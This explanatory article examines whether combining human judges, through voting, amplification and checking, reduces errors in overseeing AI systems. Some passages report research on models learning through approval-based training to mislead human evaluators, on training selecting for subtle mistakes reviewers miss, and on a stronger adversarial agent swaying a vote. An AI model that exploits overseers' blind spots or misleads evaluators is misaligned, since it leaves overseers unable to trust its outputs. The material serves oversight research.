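# Amplified human judgement: whether combining people reduces errors on hard problems, and how to measure its reliability

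## Human error on hard questions and the proposal to amplify judgement

Amplified human judgement is the answer that many people reach together, sometimes with help from artificial intelligence (AI), to a question that none of them could answer reliably alone. AI safety researchers took up the idea because developers train and check AI systems by asking people whether their outputs are good, and people are least reliable on hard questions, where mistakes often do the most harm.

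Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of fitting a model to human wishes. People rate or compare the model's outputs, and training then makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. This method uses approval as a proxy for quality, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls flawed and constrained by human error and bias. Few developers seem to have checked how large that error is. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), most of the major RLHF papers do not report in their methods sections how often raters agreed with one another. Without that figure, readers cannot tell whether the raters were consistent, though consistent raters could still be wrong.

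Oversight of finished systems also ultimately depends on human judgement, as Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They assembled 3,957 questions like those an overseer faces, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is being deceptive. Three paid raters answered each question without help, and their most common answer was correct 62.5% of the time. The questions were difficult, since the researchers kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, and the raters came from a crowd-work platform. Accuracy also varied widely by task, and was 89.7% on one set of detailed unsafe plans.

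People do not reliably notice when a problem is too hard for them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective with no outward sign. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some misread evidence of it. Giving people more time does not reliably prevent mistakes either. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which people with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

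*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) gives four reasons why a person may answer wrongly even when a right answer exists. People have biases. They lack specialist knowledge, and some questions need more kinds of expertise than any one person has. Some questions take more reasoning than a person can do. Sometimes the right answer depends on the customs of a particular community, which an outsider does not know. The first three problems get worse as questions get harder. In most fields, later experiments or failure in use eventually expose a bad judgement. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, point out that AI safety researchers cannot count on this, because an over-optimistic verdict may come to light only when a dangerous system is released.

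### How often people get simple things wrong

Answering a hard question usually involves some easy steps, and people get some of those wrong too. Raymond Panko, a business researcher at the University of Hawaii, has collected measurements of human error from many fields. His paper *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) puts the long-run error rate for simple but non-trivial mental actions, such as calculating or writing a program statement, at 1% to 5%. Two of his earlier reviews, *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) and *Thinking is Bad* (2008), add figures for simpler actions and for finding errors.

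| Task | Share that goes wrong | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping a switch | about 0.5% | *Spreadsheet Errors* |
| Typing and other mechanical actions | 0.2% to 0.5% | *Thinking is Bad* |
| Writing a line of code (four industrial collections) | 1.9% to 3.7% | Panko (2016) |
| Filling a spreadsheet cell (14 laboratory studies, 967 people) | 3.9% | Panko (2016) |
| Proofreading: overlooking a simple spelling error | 19% | Panko (2016) |
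| Inspecting a spreadsheet: overlooking an error (nine experiments, over 1,000 people) | 40% | Panko (2016) |
| Inspecting code alone: overlooking an error | 40% to 80% | *Thinking is Bad* and Panko (2016) |

The lower half of the table matters more for AI oversight because someone who checks a model's output is looking for mistakes they didn't make, and people are many times worse at that than at avoiding their own. How many mistakes they catch depends heavily on the kind. By the rough figures in *Thinking is Bad*, inspectors catch 85% to 99% of typing slips and 40% to 60% of wrong formulas, but close to none of the errors in a spreadsheet's overall design, such as an omitted cost.

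Experience reduces errors less than one would hope. Panko reports that novices make at most about twice as many errors as practised workers, and that the rate stops falling appreciably after roughly six months. These studies cover office work and programming, and many are decades old. They should be read as a lower bound on error rates for harder work, such as judging an AI system's research, and not as estimates of those rates. If careful people get 2% of spreadsheet cells wrong, a plan that requires them to be right 99.9% of the time on something harder must get the extra reliability from a source other than the individual.

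### Amplification

Amplification is the proposal to improve human judgement by combining people. More generally, it means combining many calls to a limited judge into a system that can do more than a single judge could alone. A judge is the person, or the model standing in for a person, who answers one question or part of one.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a supply contract of 120 clauses lets the supplier raise prices without the company's consent. A single person reading the whole contract could lose concentration around clause 70. The company could instead give ten people twelve clauses each and ask them, "Does anything here affect the price, or who may change it?" An eleventh person reads the ten replies and decides. To guard against carelessness, the company can give every batch to three readers and use the majority answer. The eleventh person's conclusion, which is based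 on all the others' reading, is the amplified judgement.

If people misread two clauses per hundred, a rate borrowed from the bottom of Panko's range, the ten readers in the example should expect to get two or three clauses wrong between them. Most such slips will not matter, but one may concern the price. Dividing the clauses among readers also creates a risk that careful reading cannot remove. If a definition in clause 4 changes the meaning of clause 97, each reader can be right about their own batch while the group is wrong, because nobody saw both clauses. Splitting a question into sub-questions for different judges is called decomposition. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that hard thinking in general can be done this way, with each person seeing little of the whole.

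HCH, a deliberately recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH", takes this arrangement to its limit. A person receives a question and may put sub-questions to assistants before answering. Each assistant is a copy of the same person who can consult further copies, and so on down. The whole tree can do far more thinking than fits into a lifetime, while each person in it does only a modest piece of work. Nobody can build such a tree with real people, but it is a useful target because it gives a fairly exact meaning to "what this person would conclude with almost unlimited help". It also separates doubts about whether the tree would give good answers from doubts about whether a trained model would faithfully reproduce them. One drawback is that any misconception the person holds is present everywhere in the tree, because everyone in it is a copy of that person.

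Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification, a way to approach something like HCH by training. The combined system, Amplify^H(X), consists of a human, H, and the model being trained, X. To answer a question, H poses sub-questions to X one at a time, and after a fixed number of exchanges H gives a final answer. X then learns to produce that final answer directly. At first X answers at random, so it learns only what H can manage unaided. Once X can handle simple questions, H can use it to answer slightly harder ones, X learns those, and the cycle repeats. A second model learns to imitate H's part, which reduces the human time needed. The scheme rests on two assumptions about people, which OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates with the defence of a computer network.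 A person must be able to break the task into clear smaller parts (attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, how the two might interact) and do the smallest parts, such as judging whether one line of a log file looks suspicious.

The 2018 experiments tested neither assumption. Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems, including finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, and a hand-written program took the human's place. X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while the other model needed tens of millions of solved examples. These results are evidence about learning but not about human error, because the program split every problem by a fixed recipe and received correct answers to the most basic questions. Even so, accuracy fell a little with each added level of difficulty, since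 a correct answer at one level depended on several correct answers at the level below.

### Honest mistakes, bad intent and three kinds of error

A reader of the contract might overlook the price clause, or might be paid by the supplier and deliberately not mention it. The first is incompetence, meaning only that a well-meaning judge gets it wrong, and the second is bad intent. *Thinking is Bad* draws the same distinction in office work, between errors that come from the ordinary workings of memory and attention, which make up the great majority, and wilful violations or fraud. The distinction matters for amplification because honest mistakes occur regardless of their consequences, while a hostile participant can place an error where it does harm and nobody checks. The human judges in the proposals here are mostly well-meaning, but other participants may not be. In debate, two AI systems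 argue opposite sides before a judge, and one of them is usually arguing for a wrong answer by design.

Notation from *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) helps to separate different kinds of honest mistake. It treats the human as a function H: X → ΔY, which takes a question from the set X (X no longer denotes a model) and returns a probability distribution over the possible answers Y, so the human may answer the same question differently if asked twice.

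A random error is a mistake that another judge, or the same judge on another day, would probably not repeat. If nine in ten readings of a clause are right, the tenth is noise, and asking repeatedly will reveal the right answer. A systematic error is a mistake that most judges make on the same question. When seven readings in ten give the same wrong answer, more readings only make it look better supported. A well-known puzzle comes close to this. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Panko notes that about half of people immediately and confidently say the ball costs ten cents, when it costs five. Some mistakes fall between the two kinds, in that most people avoid them but they still coincide more often than chance would allow. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) documents this pattern among forecasters. The second key update to the *International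 AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) recognises both main kinds in AI training data, where human feedback can be inconsistent and also systematically flawed.

A third kind of error arises when a process selects for the mistakes that judges miss. Suppose 90 of every 100 wrong outputs from a model are obviously wrong and 10 are subtly wrong, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. They reject 82 of the 100 and approve nine of each kind. If training then teaches the model to make mistakes in the proportions that won approval, half of its next wrong outputs are subtle, and reviewers catch only 50% of them all. After one more round, 90% are subtle and the catch rate is 18%, even though reviewers are as good as before at catching each kind. The model may well make fewer mistakes in total than it did at the start, but more of the remaining ones are of the kind that reviewers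 usually miss.

This can happen even if the model is not trying to deceive anyone. A supplier's contract template can drift the same way if the company's lawyers strike out the wordings they notice and the rest survive into the next draft. Such drift is one of the main reasons Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-written safety research to be harder to find than errors in human work. They set aside AI systems that sabotage on purpose.

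How strong the effect is in practice remains unclear. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that after such training human evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on questions about a story, and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming tasks. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the stories had been cut so short that 86% to 88% of the examples did not contain enough information to settle the question. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and training gave it a strong incentive to sound correct instead. When they repaired one version of the experiment and also switched to a newer model, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, and they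 accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, so this mechanism is better supported than the 2024 figures.

The case for amplification depends on three questions. The first is whether combining people reduces error at all, since repetition works well on random mistakes but badly on the other two kinds. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* acknowledges that a procedure relying on weak judges could amplify their biases instead of removing them. The second is whether experimenters can measure the reduction on known-answer questions, where they know the correct answer and the judges do not. The third is whether a reduction measured there carries over to harder questions, where nobody knows the answer. This last question is the hardest to settle, because a question with a trustworthy answer key is usually one that somebody has already solved.

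## How mistakes add up, and how repetition and voting remove them

Suppose a conclusion depends on n judgements that must all be right, and each is wrong with probability p. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one judgement doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another, then all n judgements are right with probability (1−p)^n, and the conclusion fails with probability 1−(1−p)^n. Engineers call a system that fails when any one part fails a series arrangement.

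At an error rate of p = 1% per judgement, the bottom of Panko's range for simple mental actions, a chain of 10 judgements fails about 10% of the time and a chain of 100 fails 63% of the time. At 5%, a chain of 100 succeeds less than 1% of the time. The longest chain that succeeds at least half the time has roughly 0.69/p steps, which is 69 steps at a 1% error rate. At best, experience roughly halves people's error rates in Panko's figures, which would only double that length.

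A parallel system fails only if every part fails. If its n parts fail independently, each with probability p, this happens with probability p^n. Suppose three people independently check the supply contract for a dangerous clause, and an alarm from any of them triggers a second reading. The company then overlooks the clause only if all three do. If each overlooks it 40% of the time, Panko's figure for spreadsheet inspection, all three overlook it 6.4% of the time. False alarms, however, add up as failures do in a series, because any one reader can raise one. If each reader raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless clauses, together they raise one on 14%. Parallel checking therefore suits cases where a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

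### Voting

A majority vote protects against both misses and false alarms. Suppose three judges answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is independently wrong with probability p. The majority is wrong if exactly two judges are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1−p), or if all three are, which has probability p³. The total is 3p²−2p³, which is close to 3p² for small p, so an error rate of one in a hundred becomes about three in ten thousand. In a chain of 100 steps with independent errors, voting at every step reduces the chance of at least one error from about 63% to about 3%.

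| Judges at each step | Judgements in total | Error at one step | Chance that the chain fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 3 | 300 | 0.03% | about 3% |
| 5 | 500 | 0.001% | about 0.1% |

Where the voting happens in the chain matters a great deal. The company could spend the same 300 judgements on three complete chains of 100 and vote only on the three final answers. Each chain fails 63% of the time. If the final question is yes-or-no and a failed chain always ends in the wrong answer, the majority of the three is wrong about 70% of the time. Voting increases the error rate here because each chain is wrong more often than right. The same happens when single judges vote on a question that most people get wrong. If each judge is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time.

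The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the general result in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that chooses between two answers, one of which is right, by majority vote. It assumes that the members err independently and that each is right with the same probability. If that probability is above one half, larger groups are more likely to be right (comparing odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the chance that the majority is right approaches one as the group grows. If it is below one half, that chance approaches zero.

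The reason is easiest to see by adding two judges to a group of odd size. They can change the verdict only if the group is split by a single vote and both of them side with the minority. They then either correct a verdict that was wrong by one vote or overturn one that was right by one vote. If each judge is right with probability p, the ratio of corrections to new errors is p to (1−p). Judges who are right 60% of the time thus produce three corrections for every two new errors, so each added pair improves the group a little. When judges are right only 40% of the time, the ratio is two to three, and each added pair makes the group worse.

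When a question has more than two possible answers, judges do not need to be right more than half the time. A large group can find the right answer by voting if its judges tend to choose that answer more often than any single wrong one. The assumption that judges answer independently is much harder to relax, and it is the one people most often violate.

### Three human evaluators

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of voting on expert human judgement in *Agent-as-a-Judge*. Three experts checked the output of three AI coding systems of that year against 365 requirements, such as whether a program had saved its images in the right folder at the right resolution. The experts briefly discussed standards, worked separately, and then debated their verdicts until they agreed. The researchers used the agreed verdicts as the answer key.

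On the output of one system, GPT-Pilot, the three experts' original verdicts differed from the key on 9.0%, 12.6% and 23.8% of the requirements, an average of about 15%. Their majority vote differed from it on 6.0%, so it was more accurate than the best expert, even though one of the others was much less accurate.

If three judges err independently with rates a, b and c, their majority errs with probability ab + ac + bc − 2abc, which comes to 5.7% for these experts. On the other two systems, the vote's error rate was somewhat higher than predicted, at 4.9% against 2.9% and 5.7% against 5.2%. At first sight, these experts' errors were close to independent.

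That conclusion is unsafe because the same three experts wrote the answer key. Where all three had made the same mistake at the start, they had no disagreement to discuss, and the mistake probably went into the key as the right answer. The experiment can therefore show that voting removed errors on which the experts differed, but it can hardly detect errors they shared. Zhuge and colleagues accept that some error probably remained in the consensus. They report that the first round took about 58 hours of the experts' time and the discussion another 28.5. With so few evaluators, they still prefer discussion to a vote alone, because the alternative, a larger panel of experts, is expensive.

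### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In these calculations the votes are always counted correctly. A computer can do that reliably when the answers are "yes" and "no", but in the contract example the eleventh person, who draws the conclusion, makes mistakes too.

John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked whether a machine can be reliable when all its parts, including those that take the votes, sometimes fail. These were lectures, printed in 1956, at a time when computers ran on vacuum tubes that often failed. One of the parts he considered was a "majority organ" with three inputs, whose output should match at least two of them. With probability ε it malfunctions and gives the opposite. (In this section ε always means the error rate of the part that takes the vote.) If the three inputs are copies of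 one message and each is independently wrong with probability p, the output is wrong with probability

ε + (1−2ε)(3p²−2p³).

If the organ never fails, ε is zero and the formula reduces to the majority of three. Feeding the results of such votes into further votes then drives any error rate below one half towards zero. An error rate of 10% falls to 2.8%, then 0.23%, then 0.0016%. An error rate that starts above one half rises towards 100%.

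If each organ fails with probability ε, the error settles a little above ε instead of falling to zero, because nothing corrects the last organ's failures. Organs that fail 8% of the time give a long-run error of about 10%. If ε is one sixth or more, each vote introduces at least as much error as it removes, and the output drifts towards being right half the time. Von Neumann called this irrelevance, because the output then carries no information about the input.

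A machine also has to compute, which means its parts must combine different messages instead of copies of one. Errors then add, up to ε + 3p at each organ, and the machine has to keep alternating between steps that compute and steps that restore accuracy by voting. Von Neumann's first construction ran everything in triplicate, and his proof that errors stay under control in it requires ε to be below 0.73%. The number of parts roughly triples with each step of depth, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10^76 parts.

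His second construction, multiplexing, needs fewer parts. It carries every message on a bundle of many lines and counts the message as "yes" if at least 93% of them are active and as "no" if at most 7% are. This works if each part fails less than about 1.07% of the time. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions in roughly 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 in about two out of ten billion. Von Neumann calculated that a computer of 2,500 tubes would need 14,000 lines in place of each single line to run eight hours between errors, which was impractical in 1952. But once bundles are that large, improving reliability further takes relatively few extra lines, and making them 25% larger would have made errors 1,600 times rarer.

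Multiplexing also requires shuffling the lines in a bundle between stages, because lines that branch off from a common source carry the same error. Without shuffling, three votes that seem independent may all repeat one mistake. Groups of people also need to avoid shared sources of error. If all ten contract readers rely on the same faulty summary of the definitions, the company pays for ten readings but gets something closer to one independent reading.

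The numerical limits belong to particular circuits, so they do not carry over directly to human judgement. But human judgement also has a threshold, and its overall error rate cannot fall below that of the last step. No arrangement of readers can make the company's conclusion more reliable than the eleventh person, who writes it. The company can fix this by also having several people write the conclusion, and by putting the final choice in a form that software can count.

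*Increasingly bizarre typos?*, an undated essay on errors in human and machine thought, applies the threshold idea to people. Once each part of a system is reliable enough, a moderate amount of further correction makes errors exponentially rarer, so a very large system needs little more correction per part than a small one. The essay argues that people correct their own errors unevenly and fall short of the threshold in many areas. Its reason for optimism is that recognising an error in a thought is often much easier than having the thought. That may be true of mathematical proofs, but the poor record of Panko's inspectors is a reason not to assume it of human judgement in general.

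Von Neumann's central assumption was that every part has the same constant chance of failing, whatever its input and whatever the other parts are doing. Near the end of the lectures he called this unrealistic. Near the beginning he had described a more realistic version, in which failures may depend on one another and on the state of the machine, but no part ever fails with a probability above ε. He did not work this version out. It is doubtful that human judges meet even this limit, since their chance of error would have to stay at or below ε on every question, not just on average.

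### Reliability amplification

Many important questions have no fixed list of answers to vote on. People can vote yes or no on whether a clause lets the supplier raise prices, but if asked what to request in return, three sensible people may well give three different good answers. In October 2016 Paul Christiano, later the lead author of the paper on iterated amplification, proposed a procedure for such cases. He called the problem reliability amplification, which means combining agents that usually work into a system that fails much less often. An agent can be a person or a trained model.

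Amplification multiplies failures. If a combined answer draws on ten agents and each has a 1% chance of spoiling it, the answer is bad about 10% of the time. If a model learns to imitate that system and ten copies of the model form the next system, its answers are bad about 63% of the time. Even a tiny initial failure rate approaches 100% after enough rounds.

In Christiano's deliberately harsh model of failure, an agent is well-meaning and competent with probability 1−p and behaves like an adversary with probability p. The procedure for a single decision is as follows.

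1. Draw three agents at random.
2. Let them discuss the question for a while.
3. Have each propose an action.
4. Hold an approval vote, in which each agent may approve as many of the three proposals as it likes.
5. Carry out the proposal with the most approvals, choosing at random if there is a tie.

If all three agents are good, the action will be good. If two or three are bad, the procedure fails, but that happens with probability 3p²−2p³, which is tiny when p is small. The failure rate therefore depends mainly on the case of one bad agent and two good ones, which has a probability of about 3p. If the group then chose at random, it would follow the bad proposal a third of the time, and the failure rate would be about 3p × 1/3 = p, the same as for a single agent.

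The group does better than a single agent only if the two good agents can recognise a good proposal, or each other, better than chance. With p = 1%, if the bad proposal wins one time in ten after discussion instead of one in three, the failure rate falls from 1% to about 0.3%. If the bad proposal never wins, the rate falls to 0.03%, the same as for an ordinary majority of three. Even a slight advantage is useful in principle, because the procedure can be repeated with three such groups in place of the three agents.

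#### Where the procedure can break down

Mistakes are harder to remove by voting in a series of decisions than in a single one. Suppose three lawyers are preparing to renegotiate a supply contract over several weeks, and each works out a different, sound plan. The group votes for the first lawyer's opening concession, which makes sense only because of what that lawyer means to demand in week three. The group now depends on the first lawyer. If that lawyer later goes wrong, the other two may not notice, and they cannot take over because neither knows the rest of the plan. Voting again at each step does not solve this. The lawyers need to build a plan that all of them understand, so that any of them can carry it on. Christiano allowed a weaker version, in which each pair of agents can share a plan and the third can arbitrate if one of them fails.

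Voting can also fail to reduce errors on a single decision when many different answers are good. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks one at random, so each has a 1% chance of picking the bad answer. If agents with different good answers have no way of agreeing that both are good, the bad answer looks no different from the rest, and no voting scheme can push the failure rate below 1%. Ordinary redundant computing avoids this problem because all the machines that work correctly produce the same output.

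The agents must also be roughly equal in ability. If the one bad agent is far cleverer than the two good ones, it may persuade them to choose its proposal. Even if its proposal loses, it can influence the choice between the two well-meant proposals in favour of one with a flaw that the others cannot see. The chance that at least one agent is bad is about 3p with three agents, compared with p for a single agent. This is a mild worry among human judges of similar training, but a serious one in a group that mixes people with much stronger AI systems.

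Discussion takes time. If each agent has a day, any time it spends proposing, criticising and voting is time it can't spend on the problem, so reliability amplification makes each agent somewhat less capable. Ordinary redundancy triples the number of machines but leaves each one as capable as before. Reaching a consensus took Zhuge and colleagues' evaluators 50% more time, even on fairly concrete questions.

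#### When capability and reliability can both rise

The proposal thus involves two kinds of step that pull against each other. A reliability step divides the failure rate by some factor R and lowers capability by an amount Δ. A capability step, such as letting an agent consult several others, raises capability by Δ′ and multiplies the failure rate by R′. Christiano's condition for making progress on both is

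Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

The condition follows from counting steps. After a capability steps and b reliability steps, capability has changed by aΔ′ − bΔ, and the logarithm of the failure rate has fallen by b log R − a log R′. Both numbers must be positive, so b/a must be smaller than Δ′/Δ and larger than log R′/log R. A suitable mixture of steps therefore exists exactly when log R′/log R is smaller than Δ′/Δ, which is the condition.

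Suppose a capability step adds 5 units of capability and makes failures 16 times as common, while a reliability step removes 1 unit and makes failures a quarter as common. Two reliability steps undo the increase in failures from one capability step. Adding a third leaves the system 2 units more capable than it started, with a quarter as many failures. If each reliability step removed 3 units instead, undoing the increase would take away 6 units, more than the 5 gained, and no mix of the two steps could improve both capability and reliability.

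If good agents could always recognise good proposals, each reliability step would reduce p to about 3p². R would then be about 1/(3p), so it would grow as failures became rarer, and the condition would almost certainly hold for a small enough starting error. Christiano thought it more likely that agents would have only a limited ability to spot bad proposals, so R would be constant. He also noted that the reliability of the starting human and of the training method limits how low p can go. He judged the condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". The inequality helps show what has to be true, but it is hard to calculate whether it holds because capability has no agreed unit.

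How much a training scheme needs repetition and voting depends on how it uses the agents. A model trained to imitate them copies their failures too. Failures matter less when the model learns by trial and error to earn an overseer's approval. If the overseer fails 1% of the time and scores run from 0 to 1, the failures change an action's average score by at most 0.01, so a terrible action still scores badly.

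#### Questions on which most agents fail

A reader objected that the proposal assumes a small chance of failure on any given input. On questions where an agent is very likely to fail, the scheme makes failure even more likely, just as a vote of three lowers accuracy from 40% to 35%.

An overall average can hide the questions on which voting increases errors. Suppose judges err 5% of the time on 95 questions out of 100 and 70% of the time on the other five. One judge will get about 8.3 of the hundred wrong, and majorities of three will get about 4.6 wrong. But on the five hard questions, the expected number of mistakes rises from 3.5 to 3.9. Most of the remaining errors are now on questions where the majority tends to choose the wrong answer, and adding judges will make those verdicts look more certain.

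The reply is that reliability amplification was meant for failures that occur occasionally, whatever the question. For inputs that nearly always cause failure, Christiano proposed a companion procedure, security amplification, which tries to make such inputs harder to find by splitting them up so that no agent sees the whole. The objector was not fully satisfied and asked what would cause a failure that does not depend on the input. In people, lapses of attention can cause such failures, even on easy questions. It is less clear that the bad intentions Christiano had in mind would come and go at random.

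### A million steps without an error

A 2025 experiment with language models shows how well voting can work when its conditions are met. The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading language models that year, working alone, usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

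Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER that made a separate call to a language model for every move. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. Each call received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the position that would result. For each move the system collected answers until one of them was k votes ahead of every other. If the model errs with probability p and all its errors fall on a single rival answer, the right answer wins this race with probability

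1 / (1 + (p/(1−p))^k).

If p is one in a thousand, roughly the rate at which the model's shorter answers were wrong, a lead of two votes gives only a 35% chance of making a million moves without a mistake, while a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer puzzle would need only slightly more voting per move.

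Small steps were essential to this. Two answers count as votes for the same thing only if they match exactly. If one call had to produce 500 moves at a 1% error rate, only about one answer in 150 would be entirely correct, and the system would have to generate a huge number of answers before any answer built up a lead in votes. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. With one move per call, voting corrects mistakes before the next call builds on them.

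Small steps with known answers also let the researchers measure p in advance. They ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, found that no move went wrong both times, and chose k accordingly. In the full run, however, one move needed 18 rounds of voting before an answer won. The system also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments), because these often came from confused reasoning. This barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, the pattern that correlated errors produce.

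The puzzle avoids most of the difficulties in Christiano's proposal. Each position has one right move under the given strategy, so correct answers always agree. Every call gets the same strategy in its prompt and passes on the exact position, so no important information stays with one agent. Meyerson and colleagues say the result is about execution rather than insight. They supplied the strategy and the division into steps themselves. They note that voting works only if the right answer is likely to turn up and no wrong answer is more likely. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers with a version in which models also propose and vote on how to divide the problem. They leave open whether important real problems can be divided into steps this small. It is not obvious that judging the safety of an AI system's research plan can be.

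### Checking with regeneration

Comparing answers for exact matches doesn't work when a question has many acceptable answers, but judges can instead vote on whether a proposed answer is acceptable. Watts and Sokol (2026) tested such a scheme in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. One model writes an answer, and n checker models independently approve or reject it. If fewer than k approve, the first model writes new answers until one passes.

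Let b be the share of answers that are bad when first written, and let B and G be the chances that a bad and a good answer pass the checkers. The share of bad answers among those that pass is

bB / (bB + (1−b)G).

This is smaller than b whenever good answers pass more often than bad ones. The good answers don't have to resemble one another, so checking works even in Christiano's case of 99 good answers and one bad one, as long as the checkers can tell good from bad. Good answers also don't have to be in the majority to begin with.

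In one test, a model had to solve a maths problem and then keep to its answer while a user insisted on a plausible wrong one. It ended up wrong 62% of the time. Individual checkers approved 73% of the right answers and 21% of the wrong ones. With six checkers per answer, 15.6% of the answers that passed were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of a single unchecked answer. In the other test, a customer-service chatbot had to keep a password secret from a user trying to trick it, and the failure rate fell from 22% to 3.2%. Watts and Sokol say an answer needed four approvals out of six to pass, but their formula gives the failure rates they predicted only if three were enough. With four, it gives a rate below 4% for the maths problem. Each test used a single prompt, and the models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, are years out of date.

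Some bad answers were also more convincing than others, and those were the ones that passed. When Watts and Sokol allowed for this, the estimated cost of making failures ten times rarer on the maths problem rose from about 4 times the price of an unchecked answer to about 10 times. They extrapolate that one failure in a trillion would cost 109 times that price on the maths problem and 160 times on the password task. Their proof that failures can become arbitrarily rare requires a good answer to be the one that checkers are most likely to approve, out of all the answers the model might write. As the number of checkers and the threshold rise together, the other answers are rejected and only that one still passes. If it is a bad answer, more checking makes it more certain to pass, and Watts and Sokol concede that nobody can entirely rule this out when there are so many possible answers.

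## Mistakes that people share

Voting fails on questions that mislead most people, and a small share of such questions is enough to cancel the benefit of a large panel.

Suppose a panel answers yes-or-no questions. Each judge errs 2% of the time on 90% of the questions, and 70% of the time on the remaining 10%, which are misleading. One judge is then wrong on 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 70% = 8.8% of all questions. If each judge had an 8.8% chance of error on every question, independently of the others, a majority of nine would be wrong about 0.05% of the time. The majority of this panel is wrong 9.0% of the time, slightly more often than one judge, because voting removes almost all errors on the easy questions but raises the error rate on the misleading ones from 70% to 90%. Adding more judges moves the total towards 10%, the share of misleading questions. Estimating the panel's error rate from the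 8.8% average and assuming independence would therefore give a figure about 180 times too low.

Narrow votes can reveal some of the panel's errors. In this example, about 5% of verdicts are split five to four or six to three, and roughly four in five of those are wrong. A company that re-examined every narrow verdict would find about half of the panel's errors. In the other half, at least seven of the nine members agree, so the vote split does not distinguish these errors from correct verdicts.

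### How many independent judges a panel is worth

The judges' errors in the example are correlated even though no judge influences another. When one judge is wrong, the question is probably a misleading one, so the chance that a second judge is also wrong rises from 8.8% to 56%. The correlation coefficient ρ (rho) is 0 when two judges err independently and 1 when they always err on the same questions. If q is a judge's chance of error on a particular question and p is the average of q over all questions, ρ equals the variance of q divided by p(1−p). In the example, ρ is 0.0416 / 0.0803, or about 0.52.

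Now consider the share of a panel's n judges who get a question wrong. With independent errors this share has a variance of p(1−p)/n, which shrinks as the panel grows. Correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (n−1)ρ. A correlated panel is therefore only as steady as an independent panel of

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

judges. This is the effective number of judges. However large n becomes, the effective number never rises above 1/ρ.

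| Correlation between two judges' errors | 3 judges are worth | 9 judges are worth | 101 judges are worth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 6.4 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.52 (the example) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Even at a correlation of 0.2, which sounds mild, enlarging a panel from 9 judges to 101 adds little more than one effective judge.

The formula describes how much a panel's split varies, not how often its majority is right. Suppose judges err 40% of the time on the hard questions instead of 70%. The correlation is then 0.24 and the ceiling is 4.2 judges, but a vote among 1,001 judges would almost never be wrong, because most judges tend to be right on every question. In the original example, the majority of nine counts as 1.7 judges but is wrong more often than a single judge. A low effective number of judges is therefore a good reason to distrust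 a panel's apparent certainty, but predicting whether more votes will help requires knowing the share of questions on which the typical judge is more likely wrong than right.

### Three readers wrong at once

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Will Beaumaster and Paul Schrater, published October 2026) measures shared errors in three existing collections of human judgements. In the first, 2,571 people labelled 10,000 images. In the second, 2,442 people judged which emotion an actor was portraying in 7,442 clips. The third contains forecasts by 6,608 people on 497 questions whose outcomes are now known. Beaumaster and Schrater calculated how often three people who judged the same item were all wrong, and compared this with the rate expected if people were equally accurate but made independent errors. The three people were all wrong 39 times as often as expected for the images, and 2.7 times as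 often for both the emotions and the forecasts.

Part of the difference between 39 and 2.7 may come from how the ratio is calculated. When individual mistakes are rare, three independent readers would almost never all misread the same image, so even a few images that all three misread produce a large ratio.

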